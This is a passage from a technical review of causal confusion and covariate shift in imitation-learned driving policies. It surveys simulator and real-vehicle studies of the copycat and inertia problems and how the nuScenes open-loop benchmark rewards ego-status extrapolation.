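All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Policies without the previous action as an input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had the lower validation loss but also the lower game score. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action by hand, so their experiments show that such an input can do this damage but not how common the damage is in ordinary driving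 data. They relied on earlier driving studies, in which histories had made cloned policies worse, for evidence on that question.

### Covariate shift driven by feedback

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues reject the causal explanation. By the standard definition, two variables are confounded if their association in passive data differs from the one an experiment would find. Spencer and colleagues could not find true confounders in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, because every variable was observed. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, ordinary cloning would recover the expert's policy.

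At the start of each braking manoeuvre, there is a moment when the pedestrian is in the road and the brake indicator is still off. A flexible enough network with enough of these moments could learn to brake for the pedestrian. In practice, the data are limited or the network cannot fully represent the expert, so some error remains. Spencer and colleagues argue that this error is spread unevenly, because the policy comes to rely on inputs, such as the brake indicator, that predict the expert's actions well but change sharply once the policy's own actions affect them.

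"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" distinguishes three regimes by whether the network can represent the expert's policy and how many of the situations the learned policy will encounter are covered by the expert's drives.

In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert exactly, so the error $\varepsilon$ can be reduced to zero and there is no error to compound. Spencer and colleagues place most standard test problems in this regime. With 25 demonstrations, their cloned policies scored 3,258 in Hopper, against the expert's 3,554, and matched the expert's 500 in CartPole. They also report that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results in experiments where earlier papers, including de Haan and colleagues', had found that cloning performed poorly.

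In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the expert, and the policy reaches situations that the expert never visited. The recordings don't show what to do in these situations, and the $T^2\varepsilon$ growth is unavoidable without further help from an expert.

Spencer and colleagues call the middle case the Goldilocks regime. The network still cannot represent the expert, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. No situation is more than $C$ times as common in the policy's drives as in the expert's. The extra cost of cloning is then at most

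$$\min(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon)$$

The invented traffic-light policy is an example of this case if training cannot remove its one error. The combination "green light, previous action brake" occurs in one of the expert's 600 frames and in 300 of the policy's, so $C$ is 300. If each wrong frame counts as 1, $u$ is 1. The bound is then 300, which equals the number of frames the policy gets wrong.

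A longer observation history can put the same problem in the hard regime. If the policy takes seven frames as input, the stuck policy soon receives seven frames that all show a green light while the car is stationary. An expert who always reacts at once never produces such a sequence, so $C$ is infinite. Human drivers sometimes hesitate or look away, which makes $C$ finite but probably still very large.

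The causal confusion and covariate shift accounts conflict less than the papers suggest. Spencer and colleagues are right that de Haan and colleagues' experiments contain no hidden variable, but a policy that brakes because the brake indicator is on still relies on an effect of braking. Causal confusion describes what the policy has learned, and covariate shift explains why this does little harm on recordings but a lot on the road.

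The two faults can also occur separately. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to walk through mazes in a hidden wind that affected both their movement and a compass. Policies that received the compass reading almost never reached the goal. Cloned policies that received only suitable causal inputs did far better, but small errors still accumulated. These policies reached 88.9 percent of the expert's performance in a maze that took about 300 steps, 71.2 percent in one that took about 700, and 30.8 percent on a task of more than 1,000 steps, although that last task also used a humanoid robot instead of a four-legged one.

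### When the expert knew something the policy cannot observe

Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if a cause of the driver's actions were hidden from the policy. Driving has many possible causes of this kind. For example, a human driver may respond to a horn that the car has no microphone to pick up, or to a hand gesture that its vision system cannot interpret.

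Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices learns, correctly, that the opened box contains the prize. The model then has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, and if it treats its choice like one of the expert's, it computes

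$$P(\text{prize in box 1}\mid\text{box 1 chosen})=1$$

The true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$, which gives no information about anything that came before it:

$$P(\text{prize in box 1}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{box 1 chosen}))=\tfrac12$$

The two calculations agree if the model can observe where the prize is, so the delusion depends on hidden information.

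Suppose the hidden information is a siren. The expert sometimes brakes on hearing one, but the recordings contain no sound, so the policy learns that unexplained braking is usually followed by more braking. If the policy later brakes by mistake while driving, its own history contains unexplained braking, and it brakes again. It does this even when there is no siren, because its inputs can't rule one out.

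Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), studied a version with repeated choices, which they credit to Ortega and colleagues. In each episode, one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one and pulls it 80 percent of the time. After each pull, the learner receives a signal of whether the lever was correct, but this signal is wrong 30 percent of the time. With enough pulls, a learner could find the correct lever.

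A cloned learner often fails to do so, and their formulas show why. Suppose it pulls a wrong lever and receives a negative signal. That signal should multiply the odds that this lever is correct, compared with any other lever, by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. But the cloned learner also treats its own pull as if the expert had made it. The expert pulls the correct lever with probability 0.8 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.05, a ratio of 16. The odds are therefore multiplied by 16 × 0.43, or about 6.9, so each failure makes the learner more confident in the wrong lever.

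In Swamy and colleagues' simulations with these settings, the cloned learner picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right only about one time in five even after 2,000 steps. A learner that treated its own pulls as interventions matched the expert. Small changes in the two error rates could make the cloned learner fail instead of succeed. A less reliable expert helped the cloned learner, because it then treated its own pulls as weaker evidence.

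A similar effect appeared in simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Giving the cloned policy five steps of history made it worse. The history did no comparable harm when the expert labelled situations the policy itself had reached.

### What more data, a simulator or an expert can fix

Under causal confusion, more recordings help only if they include enough moments when the true cause and the misleading input disagree. More data and a flexible network are enough in the easy regime, but even unlimited recordings may not be when the cause is hidden from the policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides a cloned policy's shortfall into errors from limited data, from imperfect optimisation and from a network that cannot represent the expert. More data reduces only the first kind. Another thousand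 hours of driving with the same share of changepoints would leave a copycat's average error about the same.

In a simulator, the policy's actions affect what happens next. De Haan and colleagues used this to identify misleading inputs. They trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the one that scored best. In MountainCar and Hopper this took only tens of runs. The method needs a score for each run, and for driving someone has to define that score.

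Spencer and colleagues predict that a simulator is enough in the Goldilocks regime, without new answers from the expert. Running the policy in the simulator shows which situations it reaches too often, and training can then give the matching recorded frames more weight. In the traffic-light example, the first green frame would count 300 times as much. With accurate weights, the extra error grows in proportion to $T$ instead of its square. But plain cloning already did so well on their benchmarks that there was little room to show the benefit. The method fails in the hard regime because the recordings contain no matching frames to reweight.

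Every account predicts that it helps to have an expert say what to do in the situations the policy reaches, and in the hard regime this is necessary. Swamy and colleagues prove that, when causes are hidden, a policy that learns from its own runs with either an expert or a simulator can eventually match the expert's average performance. This requires that the policy can work out the hidden information from its history and that its early mistakes are recoverable. The second condition is a serious one for a car. Expert answers may also help less in practice than the theory suggests. In Wen and colleagues' main CARLA test, 120,000 of them barely improved the driving.

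An expert's answer can even be wrong for the policy. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from a driver in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. The car should slow down because it cannot see far ahead, but an expert with a clear view would keep going at normal speed, so asking that expert more often would not teach the car to slow down. Grislain and colleagues instead added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

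Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that this family of failures, whichever of the competing names one prefers, remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They note that there is no general remedy except consulting an expert throughout, which is labor-intensive, and that each known case has otherwise needed its own fix.

Guo and colleagues study a case from robot arms. A small network learns to correct a large, fixed model from moments when a human operator takes over. Its target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly and then has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any amount of training data, and they fix it by withholding that input.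 In a socket-insertion test, success rose from 10.0 percent for the uncorrected model to 53.3 percent after two hours of human data.

Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, but their explanation of the harm also fits Spencer and colleagues' account. Learning the whole action from scratch is hard for the correcting network because it is small and has only a few takeovers to learn from. A large network with plenty of data might be able to learn it.

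## Failures observed when these policies drive

Most of the evidence on how these policies drive comes from simulators, where a policy can crash without hurting anyone and researchers can repeat a test with different inputs. Several studies found that giving a policy information about past motion lowered its error on recorded drives but made it drive worse. They are less conclusive about why, because a car may also stand still or crash because it failed to see something.

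### Past positions in Grand Theft Auto V

In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, an early comparison, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. Each policy received the forward camera image and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians, which a detector had worked out from the same image. In some versions, the sketch also showed the car's past positions as a trail. These policies had a history of the car's motion but no earlier camera frames.

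Each policy then drove in eight places that were not in its training data, two on highways and six at urban intersections. It made ten drives in each place, lasting about ten minutes of game time. If the car got stuck or stopped moving for 30 seconds, the game's AI took over and the researchers counted an intervention.

On held-out recordings, the trail lowered the error from 0.989 to 0.834. Wang and colleagues call this measure perplexity, but their description is of the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. With natural logarithms, the typical probability rose from 37 to 43 percent. The driving got worse on every measure. The average distance between interventions fell from 268.95 to 144.92 metres, interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94 per 100 metres, and collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49 per 100 metres. (The paper prints no unit for the distance,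 but the other two measures imply metres. One intervention every 269 metres would be only 0.37 per 100 metres, so the averages do not convert directly. A few very bad drives could account for this by pushing up the average rate.)

The spread in collisions between drives was almost as large as the average. However, the pattern held when the researchers drew the overhead sketch with north at the top instead of the direction of travel. In that version, the trail cut the distance between interventions from 235.85 to 96.70 metres, and the error on recordings was again lower.

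Adding a road map to the sketch also shortened the distance between interventions, from 269 to 219 metres, but it slightly raised the error on recordings. An extra input can evidently hurt a policy for reasons unrelated to copying. Only the trail lowered the error while making the driving worse.

Wang and colleagues attributed the result to behavioral cloning overfitting to the expert's data. De Haan and colleagues reprinted the numbers as strong evidence of causal confusion. Copying would produce this result, but neither group tested whether the policy relied on the trail. Wang and colleagues' paper does not separate this policy's interventions into long stops and collisions, so it is unclear which failure the trail made more common.

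### More recordings and more standing cars

The inertia problem shows that a car can get stuck even when its policy sees no past frames. Codevilla and colleagues measured how often this happened in CARLA. Their benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes, and the policy drives each one with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic. A drive fails if the car hits something hard enough or runs out of time.

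Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of recordings, all from one town. The share of drives that failed through inertia grew with the amount of training data, both in policies that started from a network already trained on photographs and in policies that started from random weights.

The paper shows these counts only in charts. It gives exact figures for timeouts, but those can also include cars that drove too slowly or took a wrong turn. The figures below are percentages of drives with no other traffic.

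| Test conditions | Timeouts, 10 hours of data | Timeouts, 100 hours | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 1.3 | 2.3 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Familiar town, new weather | 1.3 | 1.3 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| New town, familiar weather | 12.7 | 7.7 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| New town and weather | 4.0 | 42.0 | 90.7 | 55.3 |

With ten times as much data, timeouts rose from 4 to 42 percent when both the town and the weather were new, but became less common in the new town with familiar weather. The same pattern appeared in regular traffic, where timeouts rose from 6 to 28 percent when both were new and fell from 12 to 10.3 percent when only the town was. The larger dataset seems to have made the policy more prone to stopping only in very unfamiliar conditions.

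Inertia is still the most likely explanation for most of the extra timeouts. The roads were empty, so the car was not waiting in a queue. It was also no more careful at traffic lights, since the share of lights it crossed on red rose from 64 to 78 percent.

More training data can make these policies drive worse. Codevilla and colleagues found that, in most of their tests, the best policies came from only 10 hours of data. They argue that the variety in a driving dataset grows more slowly than its most common behaviour. Another 90 hours in the same town add many minutes of waiting at the same lights, but few new kinds of situation. Network size also matters. A smaller network, with eight layers, could not reproduce the expert's more complex actions and mainly fitted the stretches in which the expert stood still at traffic lights.

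### One frame against seven in dense traffic

In 2021, Wen and colleagues used the dense-traffic version of NoCrash to compare single-frame policies with policies that also received six earlier frames. For each kind of input, they trained three policies and ran each one three times through 100 test drives. They then repeated the comparison without giving the policies the car's speed.

| What the policy received | Successful drives (%) | Collisions per 100 drives | Average speed (km/h) |
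|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, with speed | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 48.4 | 15.6 |
| History, with speed | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 52.1 | 11.8 |
| One frame, without speed | 9.2 ± 2.4 | 84.7 | 35.2 |
| History, without speed | 25.7 ± 1.0 | 60.9 | 15.5 |

When the policies were given the car's speed, adding six frames lowered the success rate by almost ten percentage points. This result is only suggestive, because success rates among the single-frame runs varied by nearly as much. The drop occurred even though the policies had several standard protections. Their training data included recoveries from deliberately disturbed steering and views from two side cameras, and during training they had to predict the car's speed from the image, a measure that Codevilla and colleagues had introduced against inertia.

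The policy with a history drove more slowly but still had slightly more collisions. It also seems to have run out of time more often. If every drive ended at its first serious collision, as the NoCrash rules require, about 9 in 100 drives with a single frame ended in neither success nor a collision, compared with about 15 in 100 with a history. By this estimate, the increase in such drives accounts for more than half of the drop in successes.

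In one of the collisions, described earlier, the policy drives into a slow-moving car. The camera images that Wen and colleagues print show the car growing steadily larger as the policy keeps driving toward it. A single drive can't show how common this is, and policies given one frame and policies given a history have similar overall collision counts. But this drive does show that a policy may have all the frames it needs to detect that the gap is closing and still not brake.

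The standing failures also occurred in a much simpler simulator that the same researchers built, with a straight road, one traffic light and two actions, throttle and brake. The policy with a history completed 95.1 percent of its drives, and the single-frame policy completed 97.2 percent. The difference is small, but the researchers saw the car with a history sometimes stop at a seemingly random place on the empty road and not start again, which a misread traffic light would not explain.

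Without the speed reading, the order reverses, and the policy that sees several frames does better. The single-frame policy, which could not infer its speed, averaged 35 kilometres an hour in dense traffic and crashed in most of its drives. Adding earlier frames raised the success rate from 9.2 to 25.7 percent, a gap far larger than the spread, so those frames clearly contain information that the policy can use. Giving changepoints extra weight in training raised the rate to 36.8 percent with the same inputs.

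A single speed reading helped more than six extra frames. Wen and colleagues suggest that the car's own speed may be the main information missing from a single image in this benchmark, because the training data come largely from light traffic. If so, a policy that already has the speed would gain little from earlier frames and could still drive worse by copying past actions. Earlier frames might help more in heavier, less predictable traffic.

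In Grand Theft Auto V, the policies without a trail had no speed reading either, yet they drove better than those with one. The difference from CARLA may come from the policies' outputs. Wang and colleagues' policies chose between "fast", "slow" and "stop", and a conventional controller worked out the pedals, so the network did not need the car's speed. The CARLA policies set the throttle and brake themselves. Whether a history helps on balance therefore seems to depend on what else the policy receives and what it outputs.

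Of these studies, the one by Wen and colleagues provides the best evidence that copying caused the poor driving, because the policies that drove worse with a history also showed the larger changepoint errors and unusually predictable actions described earlier.

### Standing still or crashing

A policy that makes one of these failures less often can make the other more often. Codevilla and colleagues trained a network twice on the same 10 hours of data, changing only the random seed, and tested both versions in dense traffic in the new town and weather. One pressed the throttle harder and often ran into the car in front. The other crashed less and finished more drives, but it timed out more often and tended to stop when there was no danger.

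Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) measured both failures together in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*. Their Causal Imitative Model (CIM) uses an existing imitation planner, the Deep Imitative Model, to choose the path and a separate network to set the speed. An encoder compresses a picture of the surrounding cars into 128 numbers, and a statistical test then keeps only those whose past values help to predict the expert's speed. Two passed, and both mainly reflected the cars in front.

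The researchers ran 100 navigation tasks in each of two CARLA towns. The training data came from the first town. They counted a task as an inertia failure if the car had been almost stationary for at least 15 seconds before time ran out, and as a collision if it ended in a crash with another car. The table shows percentages of tasks.

| Method | Inertia, first town | Collision, first town | Inertia, second town | Collision, second town |
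|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| Deep Imitative Model | 40 | 25 | 30 | 44 |
| Robust Imitative Planning | 42 | 35 | 43 | 40 |
| CIM | 6 | 14 | 7 | 31 |
| CIM with all 128 numbers | 4 | 18 | 4 | 38 |
| CIM with an ordinary encoder | 77 | 4 | 68 | 12 |

Inertia failures trade off against collisions. A car that never changes speed has no inertia failures but crashes in 71 percent of tasks. The version of CIM with an ordinary encoder, which is not trained to make each number in its output describe a separate feature of the scene, has the fewest collisions because it hardly moves. Samsami and colleagues therefore add the two rates. This is better than reporting either alone, though it treats a crash as no worse than a failure to set off.

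Cars stood still less often and crashed less often with CIM than with the Deep Imitative Model. But selecting causes, the step CIM is named for, explains little of the improvement. When the speed network received all 128 numbers instead of only the selected causes, the combined failure rate in the first town was 22 percent rather than 20. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the encoder and from handling speed separately.

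An inertia rate counts cars that stood still, whatever the cause, so the 77 percent figure may include stops that had nothing to do with the copycat problem. The network that set the speed in that version received no speed reading, only the encoded positions of surrounding cars at three successive moments. It might have inferred the car's own motion from these, but the car might equally have stood still because the encoding didn't show whether the road was clear. A car waiting properly behind another stuck car in busy traffic would also meet the 15-second criterion.

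### Evidence from real vehicles

Companies that test cars on public roads have described this problem but published very little about how often it occurs. The most direct account comes from the British company Wayve. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained policies on about 30 hours of human driving in a European city and let them drive about 35 kilometres on its streets, with a safety driver ready to take over.

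They write that a policy given its current speed learns to output that same speed, which leaves the car unable to start from rest. This is a nearly pure case of the inertia problem. They also tried combining the features of several past frames, which "did not perform well in our experiments". They give no figures for either design and do not say whether the car failed to start on the road or in their simulator.

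The road tests also included a policy that received motion information as optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image had moved between the last two frames. To discourage copying, the researchers added random noise to the flow features during part of the training. Behind a pace car that stopped from time to time, this policy stopped successfully in 81 percent of 36 attempts, compared with 65 percent of 40 for the same three-camera policy without flow and 69 percent of 36 for a single-camera policy.

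Hawke and colleagues attribute this to motion information, and they are probably right, though a difference of this size could arise by chance with so few attempts. The policy with flow did slightly worse on other measures. It drove 253 metres per intervention on the test routes without the pace car, compared with 306 for the policy without flow. When following the pace car, it drove 161 metres per intervention, compared with 191. But it had the lowest error of the three policies on recordings.

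This is a milder version of the pattern in Grand Theft Auto V, this time on real streets, but it isn't good evidence of copying. The single-camera policy also had a lower error than the three-camera policy without flow, yet it drove only 222 metres per intervention. Error on recordings was therefore a poor guide to how well these policies drove, even when motion played no part. Hawke and colleagues attribute the slightly worse driving to the larger number of inputs, which made the useful signal harder to pick out.

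Waymo's best-known account of copying is closer to a prediction than an observation, though it is often cited as an observation. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on about 60 days of human driving, with inputs that included a trail of the car's past positions over up to 8 seconds. They warn that such a network can "cheat" by extending the trail. It may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and then it would never stop at one when it drives itself.

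Bansal and colleagues give the stop sign as an example of what may happen, but they report no such incident. Their experiments also don't show how often it would happen, because every policy they tested, including the simplest, had trained with the trail hidden in half of the examples. All of the policies stopped for stop signs in simulation, and the final version also handled stop signs and turns in a real car.

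In one of their simulated tests, some of the policies braked to a standstill behind a slower car and stayed there. This resembles the inertia that copying can cause, but the researchers did not investigate why the cars got stuck. The policies might have been copying even though the researchers had hidden the trail and removed long stationary periods from the training data, or they might have misjudged the gap.

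Other companies are less specific. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system, trains its policy in a simulator built from real driving data because a policy's predictions influence what it observes next. That feedback causes many errors besides copying. Spencer and colleagues, one of whom worked at the self-driving company Aurora, call this kind of covariate shift a recurring problem in self-driving. They cite published research, not records from Aurora's vehicles. Neither Elluswamy's warning about spurious correlations at Tesla nor NVIDIA's lists of model inputs shows whether copying occurs.

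Researchers still regard the wider problem as unsolved. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge in imitation learning and lists several recent driving systems that try to reduce it. This gives no failure rate for cars on the road, and simulator results can't supply one either. Hawke and colleagues found that their single-camera policy drove much better in Wayve's simulator than on real streets.

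Official investigations could provide stronger evidence. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes. The researchers who write about copying do not cite a finding by either agency that attributes a crash to it, and their published evidence does not document any crash on a public road caused by copying.

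Such a crash may still have happened. A video of a car that sits at a green light or drives into slower traffic shows what the car did, but not which input determined its action. The car may have failed to detect the light, followed a hand-written safety rule or waited for a pedestrian outside the picture. To establish copying, an investigator would need the recorded inputs and the exact version of the network, so that they could rerun it with the same scene but a different past motion.

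## Benchmarks that rewarded extrapolation: nuScenes and nuPlan

The simulator studies exposed bad driving because they let the policy drive. Much of the research on camera-based planners has instead relied on open-loop tests, which take fewer resources. Results on two public datasets, nuScenes and nuPlan, show how well extrapolation can score on these tests. On both datasets, planners given no information about other road users matched or beat far more complex models.

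### How nuScenes scores a plan

nuScenes contains 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each, mainly from Boston and Singapore, with images from six cameras. At a given moment, the planner outputs six points that the car should reach over the next three seconds, one every half second. The tester compares them with the points that the human driver reached. Papers usually report the L2 error at one, two and three seconds, and then the average of these three figures.

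There are two ways to calculate them. The UniAD protocol, named after a 2023 planner, uses the error at exactly one, two and three seconds. The ST-P3 protocol, named after an earlier planner, uses the mean error of all the points up to each of those times. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives this second version as

$$\mathrm{L2}(h)=\frac{1}{K_h}\sum_{k:\,t_k\le h}e_k,\qquad \mathrm{L2}=\frac{\mathrm{L2}(1\,\mathrm{s})+\mathrm{L2}(2\,\mathrm{s})+\mathrm{L2}(3\,\mathrm{s})}{3}$$

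Here $e_k$ is the error of the point at time $t_k$, and $K_h$ is the number of points up to time $h$. The two points in the first second count in all three terms, so they carry 61 percent of the total weight, while the two points in the last second carry 11 percent. The average therefore depends mostly on the near future, when a car's present motion largely determines its position.

Suppose the human driver accelerates steadily at 1 metre per second squared while the plan holds the present speed. After $t$ seconds the plan is off by $t^2/2$ metres, or 4.5 metres after three seconds. The average error is 2.33 metres under the UniAD protocol but 1.05 under the ST-P3 protocol. Published figures differ in the same direction. *ExploreVLA* lists UniAD's error as 1.03 metres under the UniAD protocol, while *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* lists it as 0.73.

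Most of the recorded driving also suits extrapolation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9 percent of the nuScenes data shows the car driving straight ahead. Keeping the same speed and direction is usually good enough in those stretches. They also found that the navigation command was "go straight" in 87 percent of the evaluation samples.

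The command reveals part of the future trajectory that the model must predict, because researchers derive it from the recording. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the command is "turn left" if the human's car moves more than 2 metres to the left within the next three seconds. A real navigation system may know that the route turns left at the next junction, but it cannot know that the car will have moved 2 metres sideways three seconds from now.

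### AD-MLP, a planner without cameras

Zhai and colleagues at Baidu tested how well a planner could score without camera or lidar input. Their AD-MLP is a plain three-layer network with about 283,000 parameters. It receives only 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four past moments, its current velocity and acceleration, and the command. It therefore cannot detect a car ahead or a bend in the road.

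AD-MLP had an average L2 error of 0.29 metres. The best published planner in the comparison, VAD, had an error of 0.37 metres. VAD uses camera images to detect road users and lane markings before it plans. Zhai and colleagues also trained versions of AD-MLP with fewer inputs.

| Inputs to AD-MLP | Average L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past trajectory | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Past trajectory and acceleration | 0.49 | 0.30 |
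| Past trajectory, acceleration and velocity | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| All of these and the command | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Adding the current acceleration halved the error. Acceleration closely reflects the driver's latest pedal input, so the network can use it to detect whether the driver is already braking or pulling away. The past positions show this less clearly, probably because they are so far apart in time.

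VAD had the lower collision rate, at 0.14 percent, but the difference from AD-MLP was only two or three of the 4,819 samples. The collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares, and on this grid about 2 percent of the human drivers' paths overlapped an obstacle, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP "an impractical toy" and presented its result as evidence against the benchmark. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark with more varied traffic, AD-MLP completed 1 percent of its drives. It also had the highest L2 error of the five planners tested there, so an open-loop test can reveal the weakness of such a planner if the scenes are hard enough.

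### Ego-MLP and the planners it matched

Li and colleagues objected to AD-MLP's use of the past trajectory because a human driver had produced it and, they said, none of the camera-based planners received it. Zhai and colleagues, however, list it among VAD's inputs. Li and colleagues built Ego-MLP, which receives only the command and the current velocity, acceleration and yaw angle. Its average error was 0.35 metres, so the past trajectory had contributed little to AD-MLP's success, though the two papers scored slightly different sets of samples.

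They then scored Ego-MLP and several camera-based planners with the same code. They used a finer grid and counted a plan as a collision if the car would have hit something at any of the plan's points. To measure how much of the camera-based planners' performance came from ego status, they retrained some of them with more or less of it. The last column gives the share of plans that hit a kerb, a measure explained below.

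| Planner | Where ego status enters | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at constant speed | Only input | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | Only input, with command | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Overhead map | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | Overhead map and planner | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
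| VAD | Overhead map | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD | Overhead map and planner | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

Without ego status, UniAD and VAD had larger L2 errors than a rule of driving straight at the current speed. Their errors came close to Ego-MLP's only when ego status went directly into the planner, the part of the network that outputs the path.

In the "overhead map" rows, the car's own motion enters the model by a less obvious route. Both models first combine their camera images into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid of features that represents the surroundings from above. The component that builds this grid also takes in the car's motion. This input barely affects object detection, so it is easy to overlook, but it cut VAD's planning error from 1.25 to 0.72 metres. A paper can therefore truthfully say that its planner receives no ego status even though the model as a whole does.

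### Blank images and false speeds

Ego-MLP's score shows that a planner can do well on nuScenes without cameras, but not whether planners with cameras use them. To find out, Li and colleagues changed the inputs to the version of VAD with ego status in its planner, without retraining it.

Replacing every camera image with a blank one raised the L2 error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, although the model could no longer detect any objects or lane markings. Simulated snow, fog, glare and rain gave errors of 0.44 or 0.45 metres. Halving the speed input while keeping the images intact raised the error to 3.19 metres, and setting the speed input to zero raised the error to 6.16 metres.

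VAD's plans changed roughly as if the model multiplied the speed it was given by the time ahead. If a car travels at a constant speed $v$ and the plan has it standing still, the average error under the ST-P3 protocol is $1.25v$, so an error of 6.16 metres corresponds to a typical speed of about 5 metres per second. Halving the speed input should give half that error, 3.08 metres, which is close to the measured value.

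The large error is less serious than it may appear, because a car moving at half the speed should reach a nearer point in three seconds, and the tester scored the plans against a drive at the true speed. The error shows that VAD trusts the speed input even when its camera frames contain evidence against it, but not that VAD would ignore a pedestrian.

The blank images are better evidence of neglected cameras, but L2 error understates their effect. They raised the collision rate from 0.33 to 0.54 percent and the share of plans that hit a kerb from 2.47 to 3.71 percent, so VAD evidently got some useful information from its cameras. It used them far more when it was trained without ego status, and blank images then raised the L2 error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres and the collision rate from 1.09 to 7.63 percent.

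Later papers repeated the speed test on planners designed to rely less on ego status. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, halving the speed input raised the error of a reimplemented VAD from 0.61 to 3.05 metres and that of the new planner from 0.47 to 2.41. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 0.74 to 3.80 metres for a smaller VAD and from 0.54 to 2.84 for its own model. The new planners had smaller absolute errors, but the error grew about fivefold in all four cases. This suggests that the new designs only modestly reduced dependence on the speed input at this setting.

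### Plans that leave the road

L2 error measures the size of a deviation but not its direction, so a plan half a metre too far along its lane scores the same as one half a metre to the side and over the kerb. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the curb collision rate, the share of plans that touch an annotated road boundary.

This measure shows differences between planners that L2 error does not. Ego-MLP had a lower L2 error than UniAD with ego status in its planner, but 2.93 percent of its plans hit a boundary, compared with 1.59 percent of UniAD's. Plans that continued straight at constant speed hit one 8.62 percent of the time. A planner that cannot detect a bend will sometimes leave the road, even if its path is close to the human driver's on average.

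The curb collision rate also showed a side effect of an optional step in UniAD that moves the planned path away from other road users. The step reduced the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 percent but raised the curb collision rate from 1.72 to 7.83 percent. In papers that reported only the first rate, the step would have looked like a safety improvement.

The new measure also has a serious weakness, because a stationary car cannot hit a curb. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, its plans hardly left the starting point, and its curb collision rate fell to 1.23 percent, lower than that of any planner in the table above. A policy with the inertia problem would therefore score very well. The annotations are also imperfect, as they mark some boundaries that a car can legitimately cross.

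### A weak benchmark or a copying model

Ego-MLP's result is almost enough on its own to show that nuScenes fails to penalise copying. But a good score does not show that a particular camera-based planner copies, because copying and attentive driving look alike on an empty, straight road. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) point out in *Driving on Memory* that the nuScenes result does not show that perception is unnecessary for driving.

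The 0.09-metre rise in VAD's average error with blank images is evidence about the model, but it doesn't show which plans got worse. Every plan may have got slightly worse, or plans for turns, which make up 13 percent of the samples, may have got worse by 0.7 metres each while the rest did not change. Emergencies are rarer still. If one sample in a thousand requires hard braking and the plan misses the correct position by 10 metres, the average error rises by one centimetre.

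An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how such an average can lead developers to reject a planner that collides less often on turns. They built a simple camera-based planner, BEV-Planner, without ego status, then trained a second version that also learned to recognise the road layout. The second version was worse by the usual measures, with L2 error rising from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and the overall collision rate from 0.59 to 0.89 percent. But its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 percent, and its curb collision rate over all samples fell from 4.26 to 2.60 percent.

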